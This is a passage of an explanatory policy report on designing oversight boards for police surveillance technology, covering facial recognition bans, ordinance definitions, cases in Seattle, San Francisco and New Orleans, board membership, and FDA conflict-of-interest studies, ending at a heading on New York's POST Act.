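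Members of New York City's task force struggled to agree on what counted as an automated decision system, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. The definition would determine which tools came under review. PoliticsNY describes these systems as algorithms that assist with decisions, while the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) defines them as systems that decide or predict without human involvement. A risk score that a caseworker reads before deciding whether to visit a family fits the first description but arguably not the second.

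Secrecy was another problem. AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical review by a coalition of outside groups, found that both the technology and the city's processes were opaque. When the task force finished, the city still had not guaranteed anyone a complete list of its systems. The mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, but S.T.O.P. pointed out that the officer was not assured of getting the list and, at that stage, had no budget. The group worried that the post might placate the public without holding agencies to account.

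The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) stated that its recommendations were only advisory. Its 36-page final report made broad suggestions, starting with a central office in City Hall to guide agencies, according to StateScoop. Some former members told PoliticsNY that they wished they had achieved more. Another publicly criticised the process, and the city defended itself. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called the report toothless and said that at least one member left before the end and that officials ignored several outside groups that offered to help.

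New York's police kept using facial recognition while the city's task force was meeting. They ran 22,069 searches between October 2016 and October 2019, or about 20 a day, according to figures cited by two members of the Massachusetts commission. The task force met during roughly the second half of those three years. The total is not broken down by year, so it doesn't show whether use rose or fell.

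### City bans and results supplied by others

Elected councils can also ban a technology without waiting for a task force or a proposal from the police. By the end of 2021, eight Massachusetts municipalities had passed ordinances on facial recognition. Many prohibited the city and its police from obtaining, keeping or using the technology, or any information derived from it. Boston and Brookline also prohibited agreements for an outside party to use it on their behalf. Springfield suspended its use until the police proposed rules and the council approved them.

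A council that bans facial recognition settles the question before a vendor offers a free trial or a police force wins a grant. But a ban treats a search for a missing child the same way as the tracking of a protester unless the council writes an exception. Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive of Clearview AI, had an obvious commercial interest when he told the Massachusetts commission that any ban would be devastating for victims of child rape and human trafficking. Digital Fourth, which had campaigned for several of the bans, replied that the cities had not suffered crime waves. But a city could have no crime wave and still fail to solve cases that facial recognition would have helped with.

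DeGroff and Cahn found that many city bans on facial recognition make an exception for results supplied by others. State laws in Maine and Massachusetts do too. The commission considered Maine's restrictions the broadest of any state, but officials there may still use evidence from a facial recognition search if it relates to a specific crime. Massachusetts law lets police receive such evidence as long as no public official knowingly solicited it, or helped to obtain it, in breach of the rules.

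Without such an exception, a detective might have to ignore a useful lead from a federal agency that the city has no power to regulate. But the exception also lets police benefit from a technology their city has banned. An officer could circulate a photograph to other forces without asking for a facial recognition search, and still get a name back. Police in Massachusetts already relied heavily on other organisations' systems. The agencies that answered the commission's second survey had used Clearview AI, a Rhode Island intelligence centre and, most often, the state's own intelligence centre.

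The commission proposed barring local police from asking any third party, including a federal agency, for facial recognition results unless the law expressly permits it. Police could still receive unsolicited tips. To check whether its ban works, a council could require police to log every facial recognition result they receive, who ran the search, and whether an officer had shared the photograph first.

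### Which body to set up

The choice depends on what the elected body needs to decide and whether it is ready to act on the answer.

| Situation | Body to choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No law covers the technology, and legislators want to write one | Task force | It can survey agencies, hear experts and negotiate the terms of a bill |
| Agencies regularly propose new tools | Standing board | It can question each proposal and remember what the agency promised last time |
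| Police already use the tool, but nobody knows how much | Task force, with limits on use while it meets | Members need time to find the facts, and police use could grow in the meantime |
| Elected members already agree that they don't want the technology | Neither; pass a ban | More study would only postpone the decision |

A task force is also easier to staff, because busy experts are more likely to agree to eight meetings than to years of monthly ones. But its members lose their influence once they report. The Massachusetts commissioners could not force a vote on their bill or review the 45 requests that police made in 2023 and 2024. A standing board could have asked about each type of search in its annual review.

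A city can use both, as Oakland did when it followed its temporary committee with a permanent commission. This works best if the council decides at the start what will replace the task force.

A task force can delay a decision even if nobody intended it to. The warning signs are usually visible in its founding law or in its first few months:

- The agency can carry on exactly as before until the task force reports.
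- Members have no right to a list of the systems in use, or have no remedy when an office ignores their request.
- Seats stay empty and months pass between meetings.
- The subject grows before members have answered the original question.
- Nobody has to respond to the report by a fixed date. A legislature can then leave a popular bill in committee for years without ever voting against it.

The founding law can make delay less attractive by prohibiting the technology until the elected body approves it. Vermont, Virginia and the city of Springfield had done this for most police use of facial recognition by the end of 2021. The police and the vendor then have a reason to want the task force to finish. But a useful tool may stay out of use for years only because legislators have not got round to approving it.

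## Deciding what must come before the board and what it must be told

A standing board can review only the tools its founding law covers. The law's drafters must decide what counts as surveillance technology, who is exempt and how much an agency must disclose. New Orleans police received live facial recognition alerts from a private group's cameras and software for about two years without telling the city council.

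### Defining surveillance technology

Seattle's police acquired Geofeedia without a review because the city's 2013 law did not cover software, according to *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight* (2019), a Seattle Times story carried by Government Technology. The city replaced the law in 2017.

Most later ordinances include software. Rebecca Williams compared 16 local laws for the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (2021) and found that many start from the same wording. It covers any "electronic surveillance device, hardware, or software that is capable of collecting" information that someone could link to a person or group. Because this definition covers what a device can collect, an agency cannot keep a camera away from the board by promising to leave its identification features switched off.

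Wording this broad also catches things nobody meant to review. San Francisco had to amend its definition of facial recognition after realising it included city employees' iPhones. Cambridge's surveillance reports covered a motor vehicle registry website and TweetDeck, a program for following Twitter.

Cities deal with this by listing exclusions, but these can create loopholes. Many ordinances exclude "cameras attached to government property", "medical equipment" and "parking citation devices". Williams points out that a powerful streetlight camera could fall under the first phrase and a facial recognition kiosk under the second. She suggests a broad definition based on whether a tool can identify people, with a separate list of banned tools that the city can update easily. An exclusion is also safer if it depends on what the device does. For example, a city could exempt a doorway security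 camera until someone connects it to facial recognition software.

### Old tools, free trials, upgrades and borrowed data

Five of the 16 laws do not apply to technology the city already had. Exempting existing tools spares the board a backlog, but it also excludes most of what police use every day. As a compromise, Williams proposes letting the public help choose which existing tools the board examines first. A deadline also helps. California's Senate Bill 21, which failed in 2017, would have made police stop using a technology within 30 days if their governing body did not approve its policy, according to *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology*.

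A law that applies only to purchases can miss free trials, loans and gifts, because no money changes hands. Ten of the 14 places that Fidler studied required federal funding and loaned or donated technology to go through the approval process. The simplest rule is to require approval before the first use of a tool, including a test, whether or not anyone pays for it. The rule should also cover use by individual officers, such as the Seattle detective who used Clearview AI.

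Upgrades are harder to define. Most of the laws require approval for a new use of an existing tool, but several exempt technical patches. That exemption should cover a patch that fixes a crash but not one that lets ordinary cameras recognise faces. The ordinance can make approval depend on whether an update lets the agency collect a new kind of information or identify people in a new way.

Police can also use a technology without owning it. They may get results from a neighbouring force or buy them from a data broker, and brokers sometimes supply data free, which avoids the purchasing rules. New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched* (2021) explains that they meant the city did not own the software, while officers were getting results through a state intelligence centre. The Massachusetts bans that also cover information derived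 from the technology avoid this problem.

### Exempt agencies, emergencies and federal operations

Only four of the 16 laws applied to every department without exceptions for certain police tools or investigations. New York's council cannot require approval under the city's governance structure, so its law requires the police to publish use policies and annual reports instead.

Elected sheriffs have a separate argument for exemption. In 2018, a California bill would have required them to get county supervisors' approval for new surveillance tools. Law enforcement groups objected that state law forbids supervisors to obstruct "the investigative function of the sheriff". *California County Oversight* argues that a sheriff who submits a use policy is acting for the county, so a vote on the policy would not break that law. The bill failed, so the courts never had to settle the point. Under an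 earlier bill, Senate Bill 21, sheriffs would have published their policies for comment, but supervisors would not have voted on them.

Fourteen of the 16 laws make exceptions for events such as emergencies, large gatherings or technical patches. Some emergency exception is hard to avoid, since police cannot wait for a monthly meeting during a kidnapping. But the Belfer Center survey notes that officials have justified much harmful surveillance as an emergency measure. Williams suggests extra penalties for agencies that misuse the exception and a ban on keeping the data. An expiry date and a report to the board soon after each use would also help. Large events are a weaker reason for an exception because the city usually knows about them months ahead.

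Federal agencies supply much of the equipment. *California County Oversight* cites a White House report that they made about $18 billion in funds, equipment and other resources available to state and local police between 2009 and 2014. Berkeley's and Somerville's ordinances did not explicitly mention federal acquisitions when Fidler examined them. New Jersey and Montana have addressed part of the problem with state laws that require police to get local government's permission before accepting federal grants for surveillance technology.

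A city board has no authority over a federal agency's own operations, but it can review whether local officers take part in them. Oakland gave its commission this role in 2017. Two years later the commission rejected the city's annual report on federal cooperation because the report was not transparent enough.

### Vendor nondisclosure agreements

Police often had to sign nondisclosure agreements with the manufacturer, the FBI or both before they could get advanced surveillance tools, promising not to reveal certain information about them. These agreements can prevent a board from learning what a device collects or how often it fails, and can keep evidence about the device out of court.

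The ACLU's model bill bans these agreements with private vendors, but few cities copied the ban. Fidler found it in four of the 14 laws she studied, those of Oakland, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Seattle. Williams found it in three of 16. The counts may differ because of Seattle, whose law lets the city release information under a court order despite an agreement. Fidler lists this clause as a prohibition in one place but says elsewhere that Seattle stopped short of a ban. The clause would help a defendant who gets a court order, but a board that wants information before a purchase would not have one. Berkeley allows the agreements but requires the city to make them public.

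The reasons other cities left out the ban are only partly clear from the surviving records. In Santa Clara County, only public defenders raised the subject, and the debate focused on enforcement. ACLU representatives also focused on enforcement and dropped other demands. Cambridge's first draft, in 2016, restricted nondisclosure agreements, but later drafts removed the restriction for reasons that aren't in the record. Fidler considered whether industry influence was responsible but found no evidence of it in the public record.

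Vendors have reason to resist disclosure because it may expose trade secrets to competitors. A city can agree to protect source code but refuse contract terms that would keep the board from learning what the product collects, who can see that data, what the product costs and how often it makes mistakes. The city has to state this condition when it invites bids, because once the police have signed a contract, a board that requests this information may be asking them to break it.

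### What an impact report needs

Agencies usually write their own impact reports, so the people who want the tool also choose the evidence for it. An ordinance can narrow that choice by listing the figures a report must contain.

| Claim | What the board needs to test it |
|---|---|
| The tool solves crimes | The number of cases in which police used it, what happened in each, and results from a similar period or area without it |
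| It finds the right people | Every alert, including the wrong ones, and any stop or arrest that followed |
| It saves money | The full cost, including staff and data storage, compared with a named alternative |
| It treats people equally | Where police use it and whom they stop as a result, broken down by neighbourhood and race |

Many early reports would fail these tests. The Belfer Center survey found that the BART rail system had called a tool cost-effective without comparing it to anything. Only Seattle, among the 16 places surveyed, required equity assessments, but some of its reports relied on a lack of complaints to judge whether a tool affected groups differently, even though people rarely complain about a scan they don't know happened.

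A log of alerts can settle a dispute that general claims cannot. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on the streets of a busy neighbourhood. The ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, obtained the police's logs under the state's open records law. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the logs showed the system had made many errors and had not identified a single person in the police database. The police then admitted that they had stopped using it months before.

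If nobody has used a tool locally, the agency won't have such a log. It can supply results from another city, and the board can ask for a short trial with the measure of success set in advance. The trial should need approval, for the reasons above.

### Seattle's backlog

Seattle's 2017 ordinance had few of the gaps in the city's 2013 law, but reviews were very slow. The ordinance required council approval for both new technologies and those already in use. A 2018 amendment added review by a working group of seven people, most of whom represented communities that government agencies had historically watched.

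City staff reviewed hundreds of technologies and found 29 that needed approval, most of them used by the police. They left out police body cameras and office technology. Each impact report took six or seven months, during which staff examined the tool, wrote a draft and held public events. The working group then commented, and the council voted.

A council committee discussed the first two reports in May 2019, nearly two years after the ordinance passed. They covered the transport department's traffic cameras and licence plate readers, which were among the less contentious tools on the list. The plate readers help estimate journey times, and a department official said the department never received the plate data. But each report was about 150 pages long, and the two council members at the meeting put off a vote. At that length, the full set of reports would have run to about 4,350 pages.

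Council president Bruce Harrell said the reports needed streamlining, and his colleague Teresa Mosqueda asked departments to add a summary of three to five pages. Members of the working group said the reports contained outdated and inaccurate information, and urged the council not to adopt them as law. Ginger Armbruster, the city's chief privacy officer, replied that only the rules on collecting, using and keeping data would become binding.

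Both complaints suggest separating the binding rules from the evidence. Council members could then vote on a few pages of rules, and the working group could check the evidence. Sorting the tools by risk would also help. A device that counts cars could need only a short form, leaving more time for a full review of one that tracks drivers.

Critics told The Seattle Times that the process was unwieldy, and Fidler thought some of the 2017 changes might be an overcorrection. Berkeley, with a much smaller government, was slow too. Two years after passing its ordinance, the council had properly reviewed only the body camera policy. San Diego later narrowed its ordinance, as officials complained about the number of tools it covered. Reviewing old tools takes staff time, and a long queue can delay useful new ones.

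### San Francisco: from approval first to use first

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required city departments to get a use policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, before they acquired or used new surveillance technology. Existing police tools could stay in use while their policies were pending. Residents could sue over violations, but they first had to notify the city and give it time to comply. A draft had made some violations a misdemeanour, but the supervisors removed that clause at the last reading and did not replace it with another penalty for employees.

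In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, a ballot measure put forward by Mayor London Breed. It reversed the order for the police, who may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy. After that they may continue using it unless the supervisors pass an ordinance rejecting the policy.

Proposition E lets police keep using a new tool if the supervisors do nothing, whereas the 2019 rule kept it out of use until they acted. The supervisors also now decide after the police have spent the money and trained officers, when a refusal is hardest. In return, police can test a tool quickly and bring a year of local results to the hearing. That evidence would be useful, provided the police record failures as well as arrests.

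Police started flying drones later in 2024. The city also began installing 400 licence plate readers that spring, but it had won state money for them the year before, so Proposition E does not explain that purchase.

### New Orleans: a private camera network

New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing in 2020. The original proposal also included approval, oversight and reporting rules for the whole surveillance system, but the council cut them, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition in violent crime investigations, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. The law still barred using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

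That year Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live facial recognition to its private camera network. The network has more than 5,000 cameras on property whose owners volunteer to host them. About 200 can compare the faces of passersby with a list of roughly 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some people on the list are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde chose others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

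When the system found a possible match, an app alerted officers on their phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* revealed in May 2025 that police had relied on the network for two years. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, and the police did not report any of this to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Lagarde says the system produces hundreds of hits on busy days. Those figures don't measure the system's accuracy, because one person may set off many alerts and nobody has published the number of false matches.

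Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April, while the newspaper was asking about them. Two council members then proposed an ordinance that would have let the police or an outside operator scan public places for people on a watch list. It would have banned using the data for immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Oliver Thomas, one of the sponsors, withdrew it in August. His spokesperson said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

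After the pause, Project NOLA kept sending matches to state and federal agencies, and Lagarde said it also sent city police "unsolicited" tips about people it knew they were looking for. The council had no part in the group's decisions about camera access. In September, Project NOLA cut off officers' remote access to its cameras after homicide footage reached a television producer. It restored access after a meeting with Kirkpatrick in November but left the face alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

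Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that in November 2025 officers were still sending Project NOLA photographs of suspects they wanted it to find. The department dismissed his complaint, saying that these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026, but Wollenweber had received no records dated after November.

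Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a public one because hosts can unplug their cameras. But the people walking past a bar's camera have no such control, only the bar's owner does. Kirkpatrick wants the city to run its own system, since "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana sees a danger in that too, because state or federal authorities could demand access to the city's system.

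City leaders have since been more cautious about other technology. In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* that the city decided later that month not to apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for police technology on conditions that include helping with deportations.

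An ordinance could have covered the Project NOLA alerts by defining "use" to include asking for, receiving or acting on results from someone else's system. Police would then have needed approval before they accepted regular alerts. A single unsolicited tip may concern an immediate danger, so requiring police to record it and report it to the board would be more workable than requiring prior approval.

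## Choosing the members: industry, police and the public

An impact report is only useful if some board members can test its claims and have no stake in the result. Such people can be hard to find, because experts on a surveillance tool often work for the company that sells it or the police force that wants it. Nobody appears to have measured how industry or police members affect surveillance boards' decisions. The best figures on financial ties come from committees that advise on new drugs.

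### Who appoints the members and who cannot serve

Oakland's mayor appoints the nine unpaid members of the city's privacy commission, and the council confirms them. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2016) allows each council member to suggest a name, but the mayor chooses. In practice, the seats are divided by elected office. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) list one representative for each of seven council districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor.

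The ordinance excludes elected officials and anyone with a financial interest, a job or a policy-making position in an organisation that sells surveillance equipment or profits from the commission's decisions. A vendor's employee can therefore address the commission but not vote. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Bylaws* also stop members from taking part in decisions that would bring them or their immediate family a direct financial benefit. These rules don't clearly cover a member whose charity accepts donations from a vendor.

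The ordinance allows police officers to serve as members. It lists five backgrounds for members: past or present law enforcement work with surveillance technology, privacy or civil rights, auditing, computer security, and open government. No more than two members may represent any one background, so police can hold at most two of the nine votes. They may hold none, because the ordinance doesn't require the city to fill every category.

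San Diego's board also has nine unpaid members, whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms, according to the City of San Diego. Smart Cities Connect reports that at least four members must come from organisations focused on equity. The law reserves other places for a lawyer or legal scholar, an auditor, a computer security professional and someone who works on open government. None of these reserved places is for police.

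San Diego's mayor could stop the city's Privacy Advisory Board from working by not nominating members. By July 2024 more than half of its seats were empty, and it had not met since May. The mayor had sent the council no candidates that year, although the board's chair had warned about the resignations for months (KPBS, 2024). Meanwhile, the police were seeking looser rules on where they could put cameras. At the end of July the council bypassed the mayor, appointing three new members and reappointing two (San Diego City Council, *City Council Makes Appointments and Reappointments to the Privacy Advisory Board*, 2024).

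Under Oakland's ordinance, the council may fill a vacant seat itself if the mayor doesn't name a candidate within 90 days. Members whose terms have expired may also stay for up to a year until a replacement arrives. Even so, one of Oakland's district seats was vacant in October 2023.

Another option is to divide the appointments among several officials. In Vallejo, California, council members each chose someone for a new seven-member board, and the mayor could pick any applicant, according to the Vallejo Sun's *Vallejo City Council appoints new surveillance advisory board*. Dividing the appointments prevents any one official from leaving the whole board empty, but members may feel they owe their seats to a particular politician. San Francisco puts its privacy board inside the city's technology committee, according to Government Technology. That brings the board closer to the staff who run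 the systems but further from the public.

### The Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security took the opposite approach from Oakland. In April 2024 it announced an AI Safety and Security Board, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required. The board was to advise the department and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, on using AI safely.

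Thirteen of the first 22 members were company chief executives. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, the chipmaker Nvidia, an airline, an oil company and a weapons manufacturer. The other nine were academics, civil rights and civil society leaders, and public officials. One of the officials was Seattle's mayor, Bruce Harrell, who had complained about the length of the city's impact reports before he became mayor.

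In November 2024 the department published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, written with the board's help. It recommended that cloud companies watch for suspicious activity, AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and infrastructure operators be open about how they used AI. All of this was voluntary. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, ending the board after about nine months.

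The record doesn't show that the chief executives kept the framework voluntary. The executive order had called only for advice, and the department had no general power to impose rules on AI developers. The board also never voted on a particular deployment, so there are no decisions to compare with those of a board without industry members.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds such votes. It asks committees of outside experts questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, then makes its own decision. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA's action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). Daval and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration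 Decision-Making* that when the two differed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. An advisory vote, including a biased one, can therefore matter a great deal.

Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare members who had no financial ties to the affected companies with members who had ties to the sponsor (the company seeking a favourable decision) or to its competitors.

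| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | p-value | Share favouring the sponsor if half of members with no ties do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that members with the tie were more likely to favour the sponsor. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie made no difference. To illustrate the odds ratios, the last column converts them into percentages, using an assumed starting point of 50% that is not from the study.

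Members who worked with several companies showed no detectable difference in voting from members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that those with several ties may have depended less on any one company, or may have had more expertise or been more sceptical to begin with. She also warned that a doctor who worked for one company could take money from others to look like an unbiased expert. The result does not establish that several ties are harmless, because an odds ratio of 1.16 (p = 0.48) is compatible with either no bias or a modest one.

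The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drugs. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a board, since the member leans towards the company either way.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found that members with financial conflicts made up about 13% of those at a typical meeting, and that about half of meetings had at least one. With so few of them, their votes would seldom decide the outcome. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) studied meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any of them. But it also described a 2005 meeting on three painkillers at which members with ties cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared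 with 56% for the other members. Excluding the members with ties would have changed the result for two of the three drugs.

Lurie did not think the overall result should settle the matter. In his study, 28% of members had disclosed conflicts but only 1% stepped aside. He told the Los Angeles Times that nobody would accept this on a jury (*Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*).

### Later studies give a less certain picture

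*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition the link reversed, and members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial ties did.

They also studied a 2007 law that made it harder for people with conflicts of interest to serve. The members' average expertise fell sharply afterwards, and votes for approval rose. If the law caused both changes, removing experts with industry ties made the committees more favorable to the industry. This is the best evidence against a blanket ban on such experts, although the committees or the drugs may have changed in other ways at the same time.

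A 2017 study of 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014 found no link between members' votes and looser relationships that could make them appear biased. One of its authors called the result reassuring in testimony published by CSPI (2024), a consumer group, but added that the study had limited statistical power. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

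An exclusive tie to the company under review, especially a seat on its advisory board, can fairly be considered a warning sign. The evidence doesn't support treating every past contact with industry as equally serious.

### Industry members who cannot vote

Many FDA committees also have a member who openly represents industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that this member joins the discussion but cannot vote, and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. Federal law requires some committees to include a drug industry representative whose company isn't directly affected by the matter before the committee. Industry members usually share their views without leading the discussion, according to BioPharma Dive.

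In April 2025 the FDA said it would limit company employees' membership of its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, though they could still attend meetings. The trade publication BioCentury objected in *Advisory panels need to be reformed — but not by barring industry voices* (2025), predicting that the change would be mostly symbolic and might further reduce public trust. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, said in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* that a 1997 law might protect industry seats on newer committees.

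Both sides had little evidence. The studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed cover voting members and public speakers, so they don't show whether a non-voting industry member changes the result.

Influence can also come from the audience. Across the studies in the review, public speakers with financial conflicts consistently had higher odds of giving favourable testimony, roughly three to six times those of other speakers. Speakers with conflicts made up 43% of public speakers in a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. Some of them had taken the drug and had useful things to say about it. These figures don't show whether the speakers persuaded anyone.

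Members who represent the public can also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11%, the group had taken money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study didn't test whether these representatives voted differently, but it shows that a board can exclude company employees and still have members whose organisations take company money. A technology board that reserves seats for community groups should ask who funds those groups.

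### How far the drug evidence applies to other technology

The studies mostly concern scientists with some income from a company. A chief executive's career and wealth may depend on their company, so an industry seat could produce a stronger bias than Pham-Kanter measured. The FDA also screens its members before each meeting, so people with the most serious conflicts may never vote. The effects might be larger on a board without screening, but this is an inference, since nobody has run the same study on a technology board.

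Drug committees also work with clinical trials, where researchers usually set the measures of success in advance. A surveillance board must weigh privacy against public safety, often with little evidence on either. This leaves more room for bias, though members' politics may be a greater source of it than their financial interests.

Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to several companies is particularly hard to apply to boards that write rules for a whole industry. A drug vote usually concerns one company's product, so a member who also works for its rivals has mixed interests. But rivals may all want the same lenient rules for their industry. The finding is therefore no reason to expect executives from competing AI companies to balance each other out on a board like Homeland Security's.

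### Police members

A police member usually has no money at stake but may want to use the tool, or may have to keep working with the colleagues who proposed it. The Massachusetts facial recognition commission is one small test of whether these interests affect members' positions. Its police chiefs and district attorney opposed a report that most of the other members supported.

We can't tell from one vote whether the police members were protecting their force or understood the practical drawbacks better than the other members. The vote does show the advantage of giving police a minority of the seats, because they could explain and record their objections but not stop the report. By contrast, law enforcement members could outvote the elected ones on the committee overseeing the San Diego region's facial recognition system.

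Police already present their proposals to the board and answer its questions, so they don't need a vote to explain them. If a city wants a voting member with police experience, a retired officer from another force is a better choice than someone who reports to the chief making the proposal.

### Arguments for and against industry seats

Supporters of industry seats first argue that a company knows how its product works and where it fails. The drop in expertise after the 2007 drug law gives this argument some support, though the experts in question were mostly outside researchers with industry ties, not company staff. The Massachusetts commission heard from the facial recognition companies Rank One Computing and Clearview AI without giving either a vote.

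Industry members may also get the board access to engineers and internal documents. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop when the board's questions become awkward. Disclosure terms in the contract are more dependable, provided the city sets them before it buys the technology.

The argument about compliance is harder to judge. Companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write, and executives whose companies were meant to carry out the Homeland Security framework supported it. But the framework was voluntary, which may have made it easy to support, and there appears to be no public count of the companies that carried it out.

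Opponents worry first about the agenda. Members can influence a board most by steering it away from a subject, and studies of votes can't detect this. The Homeland Security board discussed AI in infrastructure, not whether its members' companies should release a particular model, but the president's order had chosen infrastructure as the subject before the companies joined. An independent chair and a rule that any two members can add an agenda item both reduce the risk.

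Another objection is that industry members will press for softer conditions. The drug studies give some reason to expect this, but they measured votes on drugs, not the wording of conditions. Companies reply that some strict conditions don't work in practice. The board can test that claim by asking the company to put it in writing and by publishing the draft conditions as they stood before and after the company's comments.

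Finally, a company can gain credibility from the respected people who serve on a board with its executives. This concern also applies to boards that companies appoint themselves, such as Google's 2019 AI council and Axon's ethics board. Supporters of including industry members answer that companies can dismiss a board's advice as uninformed if it has none. Both problems are smaller if the board publishes each member's vote and lets dissenters explain their reasons.

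On balance, there is a strong case for hearing from industry but a weak one for giving it a vote. Most of the benefits of involving companies come from what they know and disclose, and a board can get that information without letting them help decide.

### Getting expertise without giving a vote

| Arrangement | What the board gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting industry member | Someone who can correct technical mistakes during the discussion | Can still shape how the others see the question |
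| Invited company witness | Detailed answers about one product | Leaves after the hearing, and may select the evidence |
| Written questions to the vendor | Answers that the board can check later | The vendor may refuse unless the contract requires a reply |
| Paid independent adviser | Someone who can test the vendor's claims | Costs money, and may want work from the industry |
| Academic or former employee as a voting member | Inside knowledge on the board itself | May still own shares or do consulting work |

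A small city could start with written questions and pay an adviser to review only the most intrusive tools. A permanent industry member makes more sense when a board sees many proposals from the same sector. That member should come from a company with no stake in the proposal under review, and should leave before the other members deliberate.

A board can have strict conflict-of-interest rules and still find experts. Members of the two FDA committees that review opioid painkillers received 496 invitations to 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. They stepped aside or the FDA excluded them 15 times (about 3%). Exclusions were more common on the cancer drug committee, at 57 of 673 invitations (about 8%), and the FDA granted 24 waivers to members whose expertise it wanted despite a financial conflict. Specialists in a particular surveillance tool or AI model may be even scarcer, so a technology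 board will probably need waivers too.

A workable rule for voting members would have these parts:

- Nobody votes who works for, owns shares in or advises the company under review, or one of its direct competitors.
- Members declare other income from the industry over the past few years, and any industry funding of organisations in which they are active.
- A member with a conflict leaves the discussion as well as the vote.
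- The board may waive the rule when it can't find the expertise elsewhere, but must publish the member's interest and its reasons before the meeting.

The FDA already has to publish financial waivers at least 15 days before a meeting, but it doesn't publish the permissions it gives to members who only appear to have a conflict. It also relies on members to disclose their own interests on a form. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the section on ties to advocacy groups is titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form, so a member could easily miss it.

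## Giving the board a vote that counts

Even a board with the right members has little influence if the agency can go ahead with a deployment after the board objects. Outsiders can have five levels of power, from a right to read the agency's policy to a right to stop the deployment.

| Level | What the agency must do | What happens if outsiders object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Publish a policy and take comments | The agency may go ahead | New York City |
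| Advice | Let a board comment on the proposal | The deciding body may ignore the comments | Seattle |
| Advice with a public answer | Wait for the deciding body to reply to each recommendation | The deciding body may refuse, but must give reasons | California's civil grand juries |
| Elected approval after advice | Seek the board's recommendation, then win a council vote | The council may approve the proposal anyway | Oakland |
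| Veto | Get the board's approval | The deployment stops | Detroit, in part |

Laws often combine these levels. Seattle's council also votes on each tool. Its working group only comments on the impact report, while Oakland's commission recommends how that city's council should vote.

### Reporting only: New York City's POST Act

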